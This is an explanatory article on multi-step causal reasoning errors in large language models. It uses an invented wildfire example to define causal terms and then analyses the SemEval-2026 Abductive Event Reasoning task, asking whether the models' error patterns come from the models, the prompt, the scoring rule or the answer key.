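# How large language models fail at multi-step causal reasoning

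## Causal chains, direct causes and enabling conditions

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing to predict what comes next, and then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask these models why a server went down, or why a patient got worse after an operation. Most events worth asking about have a history of several steps, so a good answer takes multi-step causal reasoning, which means working out how one event led to another through the events in between.

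Language models make several recurring errors when they explain why something happened. They may give one step in a causal chain and omit the rest, name the last event but not the conditions that made it possible, or name a dramatic cause and miss a less obvious one. Sometimes they treat an earlier event as the cause of a later one simply because it came first. Whether an answer is wrong depends on the question, and judging this precisely requires some terms, most of them from the study of causal graphs.

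### A wildfire in five events

Take an invented wildfire. An electricity company skips the maintenance on a power line. One August afternoon the line throws a spark. The summer has been dry, so the grass underneath catches, the fire spreads towards a town, and the residents evacuate. Researchers draw such a story as a causal graph, with an arrow from each event to whatever it brings about:

```
skipped maintenance → spark → fire → evacuation
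                               ↑
                          dry summer
```

Each arrow is one step, called a link or hop, from a cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop, since no event can be among its own causes. The paths in a graph of any size are made up of three shapes, which Rohrer (2018) describes for psychologists in *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*.

A chain is a sequence in which each event brings about the next, such as skipped maintenance → spark → fire. (Some writers are looser with the word. Greenland and Pearl (2017), in *Causal Diagrams*, use "chain" for any run of connected arrows, whichever way they point.)

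A fork is one cause with two effects. Suppose the dry summer also drains the town's reservoir (reservoir ← dry summer → fire). Low water and fires then occur in the same years, and the water drops first, but refilling the reservoir in July would not have stopped the grass from catching fire.

A collider, which Rohrer calls an inverted fork, is a place where two arrows meet, as in spark → fire ← dry summer. The two causes can be unrelated. In the story as told, knowing that the summer was dry doesn't help predict whether the line would spark.

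The causal structure around a link can affect how strong the link seems. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) reports that people judged the influence of C on B to be greater in a chain (A → C → B) than in a fork (A ← C → B) or when the link stood alone. Language models showed the same pattern once the experimenters raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random.

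The proximate cause of the evacuation is the fire, the cause nearest to it in time or in number of links. The skipped maintenance, three links back, is a distal cause. The two ways of measuring can give different results. The dry summer, for example, is only one link from the fire, but it had been going on for months. Lawyers use "proximate cause" differently, to ask whether someone should be held responsible for a harm. For example, a court may have to decide whether a man who stabs a woman legally caused her death if she dies because her religion leads her to refuse treatment. Courts have no precise definition for settling such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*.

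### What makes a cause direct

In a causal graph, a direct cause has an arrow straight to its effect, and causes further back along the chain are indirect. *Direct Cause* (Eberhardt) examines the philosopher James Woodward's more precise definition: X is a direct cause of Z, relative to a list of events, if some intervention on X would change Z while everything else on the list stays fixed.

In the fire example, the spark is a direct cause because preventing it prevents the fire when the summer stays dry and the maintenance stays skipped. The skipped maintenance is an indirect cause because, if the spark happens whatever the company does, restoring the maintenance does not prevent the fire. The definition requires X to matter in at least one setting of the other events, so the spark is still a direct cause even though preventing it would make no difference in a wet summer, when nothing would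 have burned anyway. In Eberhardt's example, a full tank is a direct cause of a car's engine starting, even though it makes no difference if the battery is dead.

Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables are listed, and anyone can add to the list. Suppose the residents left because the mayor ordered them to. The end of the chain becomes fire → order → evacuation. If we hold the order fixed at "never given" and nobody leaves without an order, the residents stay whether or not there is a fire. The fire was a direct cause of the evacuation on the shorter list and is an indirect one on the longer list, though the wildfire itself is the same. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), "Directness is relative to a variable set". Greenland and Pearl likewise call an arrow direct only at a certain level of abstraction.

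This matters for tests that ask models to find direct causes. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent one, a competition called Abductive Event Reasoning (AER). Systems receive a news event, a set of documents about it and four options, and must choose the direct causes. In one sample question, the event is that videos of the assassination of Shinzo Abe, the former Japanese prime minister, circulated on social media. The correct option is "A man fired twice at Shinzo Abe." Somebody also had to film the killing and somebody had to post the footage, but neither step is among the options, so the shooting is the most direct cause available. If "A bystander posted the footage" replaced one of the wrong options, the shooting would become an indirect cause by the graph definition.

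### Necessity and sufficiency

An event is necessary for an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. We apply it by changing one event, leaving the other causal mechanisms as they are, and following the arrows forward. Without the spark, there is no fire and no evacuation, though the summer is just as dry. If we remove the dry summer instead, the spark still occurs but has nothing to light. All four earlier events are necessary for the evacuation.

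The necessity test can be too broad, because many other things are necessary as well. The fire also needed oxygen, which the graph omits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an assassinated president. His grandmother giving birth to his mother was necessary for his death, but no one would call it the cause. The test can also be too strict. If two power lines had sparked on the same afternoon, each enough to light the grass, the fire would have burned even if one of them had not sparked, so neither spark would count as necessary. The law does not excuse both parties in such cases.

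Sufficiency is the other test: would this alone have been enough? Taken literally, almost nothing passes, because even a spark needs something to burn. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, therefore turns it into a probability. Consider the situations in which neither the cause X nor the effect Y is present, add the cause, and work out how often the effect follows:

PS = P[Y(X = 1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0]

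Here Y(X = 1) means the value Y would have taken if X had happened. Pearl's example is a fire that needs both a struck match and oxygen. Striking a match in a room where nothing is burning starts a fire if there is oxygen, which there nearly always is. Adding oxygen to a room that lacks it starts a fire only if someone happens to be striking a match. The match's probability of sufficiency is therefore roughly the probability that oxygen is present, which is close to one, while the oxygen's is roughly the probability that someone is striking a match, which is close to zero.

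The same arithmetic applies to the wildfire, with made-up numbers. Nine summers in ten are dry. The company skips maintenance one year in five. A neglected line sparks in one summer out of twenty and a maintained line never does, so overall the line sparks in one summer out of a hundred. A spark in a dry summer always starts a fire, and a fire always empties the town.

| Event | Would the town have evacuated without it? | Chance that adding it would have been enough |
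|---|---|---|
| Fire | No | 100% |
| Spark | No | 90% |
| Skipped maintenance | No | 4.5% |
| Dry summer | No | 1% |

The spark's sufficiency is 90% because 90% of summers are dry, and the dry summer's is 1% because 1% of summers have a spark. For the skipped maintenance to be sufficient, a spark must follow (one in twenty) and the summer must be dry (nine in ten), which gives 4.5%. The four events are equally necessary, but their sufficiency differs by a factor of a hundred. It falls with each step back along the chain, because each uncertain link is another point where the chain could have stopped.

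There is therefore a good reason to favour the cause nearest the effect, but whether it holds depends on the probabilities. In a rainy country with faulty power lines, where nine summers in ten bring a spark but only one in ten is dry, the spark would score 10% and the dry summer 90%.

### Triggers and enabling conditions

A trigger is an event that sets off an effect. An enabling condition is something the effect could not have happened without, but that did not set it off. When a spark starts a fire during a dry summer, the spark is the trigger and the dry summer is an enabling condition.

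The distinction between causes and enabling conditions feels obvious but is hard to derive from anything more basic. *Causes versus enabling conditions* (Cheng and Novick, 1991) begins with an air crash. Investigators will blame a failed component and not gravity, although the plane would have stayed up if either had been absent. Both were necessary for the crash, and together with the other necessary factors they were sufficient, so necessity and sufficiency do not distinguish the cause from the enabling condition. John Stuart Mill concluded in 1843 that people choose "the cause" from a set of conditions capriciously. The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré replied that people follow a logic, choosing whatever was abnormal in the circumstances. Oxygen is not normally the cause of a fire, but it can be in a laboratory that tries to keep oxygen out.

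Cheng and Novick argue that a cause is a factor that varies with the effect across the set of cases the questioner has in mind. A factor that is constant across that set can only be an enabling condition. Among the dry summers in one valley, the spark is the cause because it separates the years with a fire from the years without. If that valley is compared with a wet one where the lines spark just as often, the dryness becomes the cause. Pearl adds a chemist's view, which swaps the labels. Fire is oxidation, so oxygen is the active agent and the match only supplies heat.

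The distinction between causes and enabling conditions does not match the distinction between direct and indirect causes. The dry summer is an enabling condition for the fire, but it is also a direct cause, one arrow away in the causal graph. AER merges the two distinctions, because Cao and colleagues want systems to choose the causes that directly trigger an event and leave out background conditions. In their flood example, heavy rain is the right answer and global warming is a tempting wrong one. Merging the distinctions does no harm there, since warming acts on the flood through the rain and is indirect anyway. In the wildfire example, however, a model that chose both the spark and the dry summer would be right by the graph and could well lose marks.

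### Three questions about causes

Researchers test models' "causal reasoning" with at least three different questions, and the same answer can be right for one and wrong for another.

The simplest question is whether A caused Y. Bulbulia's *Methods in Causal Inference Part 1* gives the usual criterion: A causes Y if altering A would change Y. The skipped maintenance caused the evacuation, three steps down the chain, although causation does not always carry through a chain in this way. The low reservoir did not cause the fire, even though it came first.

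Asking for all the causes is more demanding. For the evacuation, the correct answer lists four events. For the direct causes of the fire, it lists two, the spark and the dry summer, so a model that answers only "the spark" is wrong even though the spark was a cause.

In ordinary life, the question people ask most often is what *the* cause was. Philosophers and psychologists call choosing one cause from several "causal selection". "The spark" is a fair answer. Someone comparing the two valleys could fairly say "the dry summer", and an inspector of power lines would have good reason to say "the maintenance". A causal graph can't settle which answer is best, because it includes all three causes.

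A finding that models leave out causes is only as strong as the evidence that they knew they had to list them all. AER is ambiguous on this point. Cao and colleagues first describe the task as finding "the most plausible and most direct cause", but later say it measures whether systems recover a "complete and plausible set of direct causes". A system that followed the first description and chose a single cause would give an incomplete answer to the 43.58% of training and development questions that have more than one correct option.

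### Answering at once and reasoning in writing

The way a model answers also matters. It can answer immediately, or it can write out its reasoning first, a method called chain-of-thought (the "chain" is the series of written steps, not a causal chain). Each new word a model produces depends on the text before it, including the text it has just written. A model that has written "the fire started from a spark, and the spark came from the power line" can use those links to reach its conclusion. If it answers immediately, it has to get from the evacuation to the maintenance without any written steps in between.

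In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared immediate answers with answers given after an instruction to think step by step. They tested more than 20 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each problem was a collider in which either of two causes could produce the effect by itself, and models answered with a probability from 0 to 100. The problems left out the base rates and the strengths of the causes, so no single number was correct, and the researchers looked instead for sensible patterns in the answers.

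One such pattern is explaining away. Suppose either a campfire or the power line could have lit the grass. Once investigators find the remains of a campfire, the power line should seem a less likely cause. The 48 students who supplied the human baseline adjusted by only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the models adjusted much more. Many models adjusted less when the researchers added irrelevant sentences to the problems, but reasoning in writing largely restored the adjustment.

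That is decent evidence that written reasoning protects against distraction. It is weaker evidence about long causal stories, because a collider of three events has no intermediate steps for a model to lose. However, Cao and colleagues report that some AER teams found step-by-step prompting could lower their scores by building on reasoning that was false from the start.

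## The fourteen-model study that named the three patterns

The team that won the AER competition named three of the errors. Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, compared the answers of 14 language models and found that the models made similar mistakes. They called the three patterns causal chain incompleteness (giving one link and omitting the rest), proximate cause preference (favouring the nearest cause over enabling conditions) and salience bias (favouring the dramatic cause). The evidence for all three comes from 42 multiple-choice questions, so the question format and scoring matter a good deal.

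### The questions and the marks

SemEval is an annual workshop whose organisers set tasks in language processing and rank the systems that teams enter. For AER, the twelfth task of 2026, Cao and colleagues made 2,831 questions from news reports published between June 2016 and November 2025. The reports cover 60 topics, including Brexit, the storming of the US Capitol and the launch of ChatGPT. Each topic comes with about 20 documents, totalling some 28,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). Some documents share keywords with the topic but concern something else, because the organisers wanted the evidence to be as messy as a real news search. In a pilot on 200 questions, GPT-4 scored 68.7 out of 100 with the full documents and 70.4 with a clean summary. Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 53.7 with the documents and 60.7 with the summary.

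Each question names an event and offers four possible causes. In one, the event is the Chinese government's criticism of Japan's plan to release wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant. The right options are that Japan's cabinet approved the plan and that Japan announced it. One wrong option is that the plant's operator had used water to cool the nuclear fuel since 2011. There would have been no wastewater without the cooling, but it is a background factor, and the organisers deliberately used those as wrong options. Other wrong options are events that happened after the one in question, or that involve the same people or places but did not cause it.

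An answer scores 1 if it matches the right options exactly, 0.5 if it contains some of them and nothing else, and 0 if it contains any wrong option. A system's score is its average over all the questions.

Under this rule, adding an option lowers a system's expected score unless the system is fairly sure the option is right. Suppose a system knows that A is right and that C and D are wrong, and thinks B is right with probability p. Answering A alone scores 1 if B is wrong and 0.5 if B is right, for an expected score of 1 − p/2. Answering A and B scores 1 if B is right and 0 otherwise, for an expected score of p. Adding B therefore raises the expected score only when p is greater than 2/3. Cao and colleagues report that many teams tuned their systems to be cautious for this reason.

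A system can also score well without ever giving more than one option per question. The error analysis used the 400 development questions, which teams had for trying out their systems, and 190 of them have more than one right option. A system that always gave exactly one right option would score 0.76.

### Fourteen models on 400 questions

Six of the 14 models were versions of Anthropic's Claude. Two were versions of Google's Gemini, two were DeepSeek models, and there was one each from OpenAI's GPT, Moonshot's Kimi, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Every model read the documents, wrote a sentence or two about each option and then gave the letters of the options it chose.

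Karafyllis and colleagues list scores for 15 setups of these and closely related models, from 0.611 for Qwen3-32B to 0.828 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model writes out long working before it answers. A system that always named one correct cause and stopped there would score 0.76. Four of the 15 setups scored below that, and the best scored less than 0.07 above it.

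Extended thinking helped each time the team ran a model both with and without it. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 0.781 to 0.794, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.790 to 0.828 and DeepSeek V3.1 from 0.709 to 0.774. These gains come on top of the short written analysis that every model produced anyway. They may owe something to luck, since Karafyllis and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two models. (That is hard to believe of models 22 points apart, but plausible for gaps of a few points.)

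The models did much better on questions with one correct option than on questions with several. The table gives exact-match scores, without partial credit, for three of the strongest models.

| Model | One right option | Several right options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 88.6% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.2% | 63.7% |

Karafyllis and colleagues report a gap of 25 to 56 points across the 14 models, but in their own figures Gemini 3 Flash's gap is only 21.5 points. GPT-5.2 was the best of the three on single causes and the worst on multiple causes. Part of the gap is expected, because a model has three chances to make a mistake on a question with three right options.

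The team counted 1,389 under-selections, where a model chose only some of the right options, and 52 over-selections. The 14 models gave 2,660 answers to questions with several right options, so about half of those answers were incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking failed to match the answer key on 75 of these questions, and its overall score implies that 60 of those answers were correct but partial. The team's instruction to include only causes sufficient by themselves may have encouraged partial answers.

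AER teams ran into different problems. In *uir-cis at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed their system to stop the older Qwen2.5 from choosing too many options.

The 14 models also agreed with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Models from the same family agreed more (0.79) than models from different families (0.66). Agreement was among the lowest on topics with complex causes, such as the protests after the killing of George Floyd, where 72% of the questions had several right options.

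The models' errors also overlapped, at twice the rate expected if they were independent. Karafyllis and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the same habits from similar training text. The overlap could also come from some questions being harder for any reader, or from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model wrong at once.

### The questions that no model matched

At least one model matched the answer key exactly on 358 of the 400 questions. Karafyllis and colleagues give 0.895 (358/400) as the score of an ideal system that always picked the best model for each question. With the competition's half marks, that system would score 0.94.

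No model matched the key on the other 42 questions. On these, the models chose 1.2 options on average where 2.4 were right, and in 83% of cases the most common answer was a single letter. The team sorted the questions by what had gone wrong:

| Group | Questions | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain incompleteness | 18 | Chose one link of a chain and omitted the others |
| Proximate cause preference | 11 | Chose the nearest cause and omitted an enabling condition |
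| Salience bias | 9 | Chose the dramatic cause and omitted a quieter one |
| Wrong consensus | 4 | Mostly agreed on a wrong option |

These 42 questions make up less than half of any one model's errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, for example, missed an exact match on 99 questions, and some other model answered at least 57 of those perfectly. The team did not sort those misses, which may contain a different mix of errors. It also reports no written criteria for the sorting and no independent check by a second reader, although several of the questions could fit more than one group.

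**Incomplete chains.** In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers annulled the decree, and the opposition moved to impeach him. One development-set question has three correct options that cover this chain, and all 14 models chose the same single option.

The team's paper doesn't give the wording of that question, but *semeval2026 task12 dataset*, the public release of the data, includes a training question about the same events. It asks what caused the impeachment motion. The correct answers are the declaration of martial law, the soldiers storming the Assembly and the annulment, while the crowd of protesters outside is an incorrect answer. "He declared martial law" would be a good answer if somebody asked for *the* cause, but as a list of causes it leaves out two of the three.

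The answer is less clearly incomplete as a list of *direct* causes. Once the list includes the raid and the annulment, the declaration is a direct cause only if legislators would have moved to impeach Yoon for the decree itself, even without a raid. They might well have, but a reader could reasonably draw the causal graph with or without that direct link.

Four questions about the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 follow the same pattern. The chain runs from protest to breach to lockdown to the halt in certifying Joe Biden's victory, and the models repeatedly missed the middle steps. However, the answer key is inconsistent about how much of a chain it includes, so a model that omits a link has not necessarily failed to identify it. For a training question about why three Capitol security officials resigned, the right options include both the storming and the lockdown that followed.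 For another about why five people died in the riots, the storming is the only right option, and Donald Trump's call to march on the Capitol, one link further back, is wrong.

**Nearest causes.** One question asks why Taliban fighters spread across Kabul's streets when they took the city in August 2021. Twelve of the 14 models answered that President Ashraf Ghani had fled the country, but the right option was that US troops had begun withdrawing from Afghanistan in early July. On another Afghanistan question, all 14 models chose Ghani's flight, omitted the withdrawal and scored zero. Karafyllis and colleagues count this second case as under-selection, but the models' answers were wrong as well as incomplete.

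The US withdrawal resembles the dry summer in the wildfire example, and Ghani's flight resembles the spark. The team treats choosing the spark as a bias, but Cao and colleagues want systems to prefer triggers to background conditions, as in their flood example. By that standard, the models' answer looks at least as good as the official one.

Five more questions concern Brexit. The models chose the option that Britain voted to leave the European Union and missed the option that it held a referendum. Both happened on the same day, so the models cannot have been choosing the more recent event. They may have been choosing the event closer to the effect in the causal chain. For an effect such as the fall in global markets, that would be correct by the graph definition. If we hold the result fixed at "leave", whether there was a referendum makes no further difference to the markets, so the referendum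 is an indirect cause.

The count of 11 is also generous, because five of the cases are Brexit questions that involve the same pair of statements. Those five are closer to one observation than to five.

Karafyllis and colleagues list nine of the hardest questions in the development set. They label three as cases where the models wrongly preferred the nearer cause, but two others, about the collapse of Credit Suisse and the coup in Myanmar, as cases where nearly all the models wrongly preferred the more distant one. The evidence for under-selection as a general pattern in these models is much stronger than the evidence for a preference for near causes.

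**Dramatic causes.** In August 2020 an explosion at the port of Beirut killed at least 200 people, and Lebanon's government resigned. In one question, the models had to choose what caused the prime minister's resignation. All 14 chose the option about the explosion and its death toll but missed a second correct option, about the medical infrastructure the explosion destroyed.

Salience bias is one explanation, since deaths make bigger headlines than damaged clinics. But the two options describe the same explosion, and a model could have left out the damage because it had already chosen the event that caused it. It could also have concluded that ministers resigned over the deaths and would have done so even if the clinics had survived. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that presents the same cause in more and less dramatic forms and changes nothing else. The AER questions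 don't do that, so salience bias is the least well supported of the three patterns.

**Shared wrong answers.** On the wrong-consensus questions, models agreed on an option that the answer key marks as incorrect. On a question about Elon Musk and the US government's cost-cutting body DOGE, 13 of the 14 models chose the same wrong option. On one about the Chinese company DeepSeek, all 14 scored zero, but only seven chose the same answer. Karafyllis and colleagues accept that the key may be doubtful in places. For example, 12 models failed a question about fires in the Amazon, but the researchers say its documents support more than one reasonable reading.

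### How the winning system reached 0.95

The team's own entry won with 0.95. The next two systems on the organisers' leaderboard of 19 scored 0.91 and 0.90, the tenth scored 0.78 and the last 0.30. (Terao and Tachioka (2026), in *d-itlab at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, who built the system with 0.91, give their rank as third of 116 teams, but the organisers list it second.)

The winning system first used a search program to link similar documents, keep those connected to the question and drop about a quarter of the material. A language model then answered the question, in some versions several times with a majority vote. Finally, eight fixed rules changed some of the answers.

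The search added less than one point for recent models but nine for the older Claude Haiku 3.5 on a sample of 100 questions. Voting added 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the development questions and nothing on the test questions. The rules never turned a right answer into a wrong one, and they raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 0.828 to 0.884 on the development questions, the largest gain of any stage.

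The rules do not involve causal reasoning. They exploit three quirks in how the organisers assembled the questions.

The same sentence appears twice among the four options in more than a fifth of the training and development questions. Both copies must be right or both wrong, so if the model has chosen one, the rule adds the other. These repeats also inflate the number of questions that seem to have several causes. Of the 100 training questions on the dataset's page, 48 have more than one right letter, but in 14 of those the right options are a single sentence appearing twice. A model that chooses only one copy gets half marks for an incomplete answer, even though it has found every cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed this correction on 13 development questions, although the team had told it to choose both copies, so some of the 1,389 under-selections probably left out only a duplicate.

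Another quirk is the option "None of the others are correct causes", which appears in about one question in seven. A model that chooses it along with another option contradicts itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this on six questions, and the rule raised its score on all six from zero to full marks. The option also appears in 11 of the 100 training questions on the dataset's page and is correct every time. If that holds throughout the data, a system could get full marks on those questions just by choosing it whenever it appears.

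The most helpful quirk was that many questions are siblings, meaning they ask about the same event with a different selection or order of options. For example, several training questions ask why ChatGPT quickly reached one million daily users. One lists a test version of the image generator DALL-E 2, the training of an earlier model called InstructGPT, a step in ChatGPT's own training, and "none of the others". If a model correctly answers "none", the rules mark the other three options as wrong in every question about that event. This leaves two candidates in a sibling question that also lists DALL-E 2 and InstructGPT. If the model picks the right one there, that millions of people began using ChatGPT as soon as it launched, the rules select the same sentence in every other sibling that contains it, including one where it appears twice.

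The rules added 5.6 points on the development questions. Copying answers between siblings in this way accounted for 1.8 of those points, the "none" rule for 1.5, and repeats within a question for 1.4. The other rules together added one point.

The team had run GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. The rewritten prompts already contained instructions about the repeats and the "none" option, so the team did not have to look for either. Karafyllis and colleagues acknowledge that the rules rely on the structure of this task and would need changes to work on another.

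On the test set, which covers 24 topics absent from the training and development questions, the rules raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 0.904 to 0.952, GPT-5.2 from 0.912 to 0.949, and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.907 to 0.943. Without the rules, each model would have roughly tied with the runner-up, and a combination of all three scored somewhat higher, at 0.926.

The models could have scored high on the test while still leaving out causes, because only 18.3% of the test questions have more than one right option, compared with 47.5% of the development questions. A system that always found one right cause and stopped would have scored 0.91 on the test set, about the same as the three models scored without the rules.

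The newest models in the study date from the end of 2025. Other entrants' papers, published in July 2026, describe still older models, such as Qwen3-8B in *sutta at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Zou, Yang and Zeng, 2026). As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published run of AER on any model released later in 2026, so nobody has shown whether newer models still stop at one cause on these questions. The organisers have since published the test answers, so anyone who runs the task on a newer model will have to consider whether the answers were in its training data.

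## Whether the three patterns belong to the models or to the test

Karafyllis and colleagues attribute the shared errors to "shared pretraining priors" (tendencies the models picked up from similar training text) "rather than prompt-specific artifacts". Their main evidence is that models from seven companies made the same mistakes.

But the models had more in common than their training text. All 14 received the same instructions and options, and the team marked them against the same answer key. If an exam tells students to give only reasons that are sufficient on their own, most students will give one reason, whichever school they went to. The agreement between models shows that the errors aren't limited to one company's product, but not whether they come from the models or from the test.

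### The instructions

The team's prompt told models to "choose ALL that apply", but most of its other advice favoured choosing fewer options. The team told models to "Avoid multi-step causal chains or indirect relationships". Models were to choose several options only if "each cause has strong evidence and is individually sufficient", and then confirm that each one could have caused the event by itself. If no option seemed perfectly sufficient, they were to choose the single best-supported one.

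As the wildfire example showed, almost no cause is sufficient by itself. A model that took the prompt literally would find neither the spark nor the dry summer sufficient, so it would follow the fallback instruction and answer with one letter, which the team would have counted as an error.

A sufficiency test could produce all three patterns. The table compares the results of this test with those of a necessity test for causes that the models left out of their answers. The judgements are rough, and a historian might dispute some of them.

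| Event | Cause the models chose | Cause they left out | Was the omitted cause enough by itself? | Would the event have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets fell after the Brexit vote | Britain voted to leave | Britain held a referendum | No | No |
| The Taliban spread across Kabul | President Ghani fled | US troops began to withdraw | No | Probably not |
| The opposition moved to impeach Yoon | He declared martial law | The Assembly annulled the decree | No | Unclear |
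| Lebanon's prime minister resigned | The explosion killed at least 200 people | The explosion destroyed medical infrastructure | Probably not | Probably yes |

The omitted causes all fail the sufficiency test. The referendum could have gone the other way, and a government is less likely to fall because of damaged clinics than because of 200 deaths. A model that followed the instructions would therefore seem to prefer near causes in the first two cases, leave out a link in the causal chain in the third, and favour the dramatic cause in the fourth.

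The prompt can't be the whole explanation, though. A model that applied the sufficiency test strictly would almost never choose two options, yet on the questions with several right answers, GPT-5.2 matched the key exactly 53% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 64%. Both models read the same prompt, so the 11-point difference between them must come from the models or from chance.

The instruction to avoid multi-step chains came from the team's work with GEPA, a prompt-rewriting program that started from a bare description of the task. The best prompt it produced described strong causes as one or two steps from the event and more distant ones as usually background. This suggests that preferring near causes raises the score on most AER questions. If so, the answer key partly rewards the models' preference for near causes.

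However, GEPA relies on a language model to suggest the changes, so it cannot find reasoning strategies that the model lacks, as Karafyllis and colleagues note. The rule about near causes may therefore have started as a tendency of that model, even if it survived because it scored well.

After studying the hardest questions, Karafyllis and colleagues wrote a second prompt. It replaced what they call a "strict proximity rule" with a necessity test: "Could the target have occurred without this event?" It allowed enabling conditions at any distance, told the model to reconsider the remaining options after finding the strongest cause, and warned that selecting a wrong extra option would score zero. Its score could have shown how much the original wording mattered, but they don't report one.

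A model that followed the new prompt would not necessarily have scored higher. One wrong option in the question about China's criticism, the water that cooled the fuel at Fukushima, passes the necessity test, so the model might well have chosen it and scored zero.

### The marks

The scoring rule gives systems a second reason to choose only one cause. As calculated in the previous section, a system that is sure of option A should add option B only if B has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. The rule favours caution more strongly when both options are doubtful.

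Suppose a system is sure of A and thinks that B and C each have probability p of being right, independently of each other. The expected scores are:

- A alone: 1 − p + p²/2
- A and B: p − p²/2
- A, B and C: p²

The first expression exceeds the second by (1 − p)², which is never negative, so naming exactly two options never has a higher expected score than naming one. Naming all three does better than naming one only when p is above √3 − 1, or about 0.73. At p = 0.7, the most likely outcome is that all three options are right (a 49% chance), but answering A alone has an expected score of 0.545, compared with 0.49 for answering all three.

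A system built to maximise its score would therefore often leave out causes it rated as probably right. But the prompt that Karafyllis and colleagues printed doesn't mention the marks, so the 14 models had no stated reason to do this arithmetic. The scoring rule could affect their answers only through the people and programs that designed the prompt, such as GEPA, which used the same marks to evaluate its prompts.

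The rule also influenced other teams. Cao and colleagues write that it encouraged systems to behave like "cautious verifiers". The runner-up system, by Terao and Tachioka, judged each option separately in several rounds, each stricter than the last.

An experiment by the winning team offers some evidence of whether the models were selecting too few options. The team ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each development question and combined the answers in different ways. Accepting every option that appeared in any run scored 0.788, slightly below the 0.790 of a single run. Accepting options that appeared in at least two runs scored 0.806, and accepting only those that appeared in all three scored 0.784. Gemini 3 Flash also scored lower when every option from any run was accepted (0.788) than in a single run (0.804).

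If the models had wavered over the missing causes, the loosest rule should have recovered many of them. It may have recovered some, but it also let in enough wrong options to cancel the gain. So the models either left out the same causes consistently or had few correct ones left to add, and neither looks like guessing how far to hedge. A fixed habit in the models would explain this, but so would the prompt, which was the same in all three runs.

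### The answer key

The test can identify a model's errors reliably only if its answer key is right, and language models helped to write that key. GPT-4.1 extracted events from the news reports, GPT-4.5 arranged them in timelines, and people checked the results. The organisers treated every earlier event on a timeline as a possible cause of each later one. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scored each pair of events from 0 to 100 for how strongly one caused the other, and the organisers used the spread of the three scores to find uncertain pairs.

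Three human annotators then independently gave each remaining pair one of three labels. "No causal relation" meant that the earlier event was not a direct cause. "Moderate" meant some direct connection, but with evidence limited in strength or exclusivity. "Strong" meant a clear, well-supported direct cause. The organisers threw out pairs on which all three annotators disagreed and otherwise kept the majority label.

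Cao and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The annotators' alpha was 0.51, so they disagreed about half as much as they would have if they had assigned the same labels at random. If random labelling would produce disagreement on 60% of comparisons, for example, the annotators disagreed on about 29%. Klaus Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones.

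The figure may make the key look worse than it is, because some of the disagreement could be between "moderate" and "strong", which would not affect the key if both counted as right answers. Cao and colleagues don't explain how they turned the three labels into right and wrong options.

Even a fairly accurate answer key could produce the 42 questions that no model matched. If each of a question's four options had a 2.7% chance of being mislabeled, about 10% of questions would contain at least one error. That is roughly 42 of the 400, and even a model that reasoned perfectly would miss all of them.

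Random mistakes in the answer key would produce both apparent omissions and apparent additions. A correct answer would look like an omission if the key wrongly marked an option as a cause, and like an addition if the key wrongly rejected a real cause. About 39% of the options in the training and development questions are right and 61% are wrong, so about three in five random mistakes would look like omissions. Of the 42 failures, 38 were omissions.

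The annotators' judgments could explain that imbalance only if they were consistently more generous than the models', and the definitions suggest that they may have been. A "moderate" cause needs only some direct connection to the event, while the prompt asked for causes that were each sufficient on their own. If the organisers counted moderate causes as right, the prompt steered models away from options that the answer key required.

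The answer key could also be biased in the models' favour. The three models that scored the pairs were older members of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, which the study also tested. If these families tend to dismiss enabling conditions, the scoring models would have given some of those conditions low scores, and the organisers used low-scoring events as wrong options. The key would then share part of the bias, and the study would understate it.

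Enabling conditions are a particular problem because the answer key accepts some and rejects others. The Brexit referendum and the US withdrawal from Afghanistan count as right answers in the questions the models missed, while the cooling water at Fukushima counts as a wrong one. A model that leaves out such conditions may be reasoning badly about causes, or it may not know which conditions the annotators accept.

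One small model did learn where the line was on familiar topics. In *YNU-HPCC at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, Sun, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained a version of DeBERTa, a language model far smaller than any of the 14. It scored 0.971 on the development questions, which means it lost about 11.5 marks out of 400. Every answer that isn't an exact match loses at least half a mark, so it failed to match the key on at most 23 questions. It must therefore have matched the key on at least 19 of the 42 questions that all the large models got wrong.

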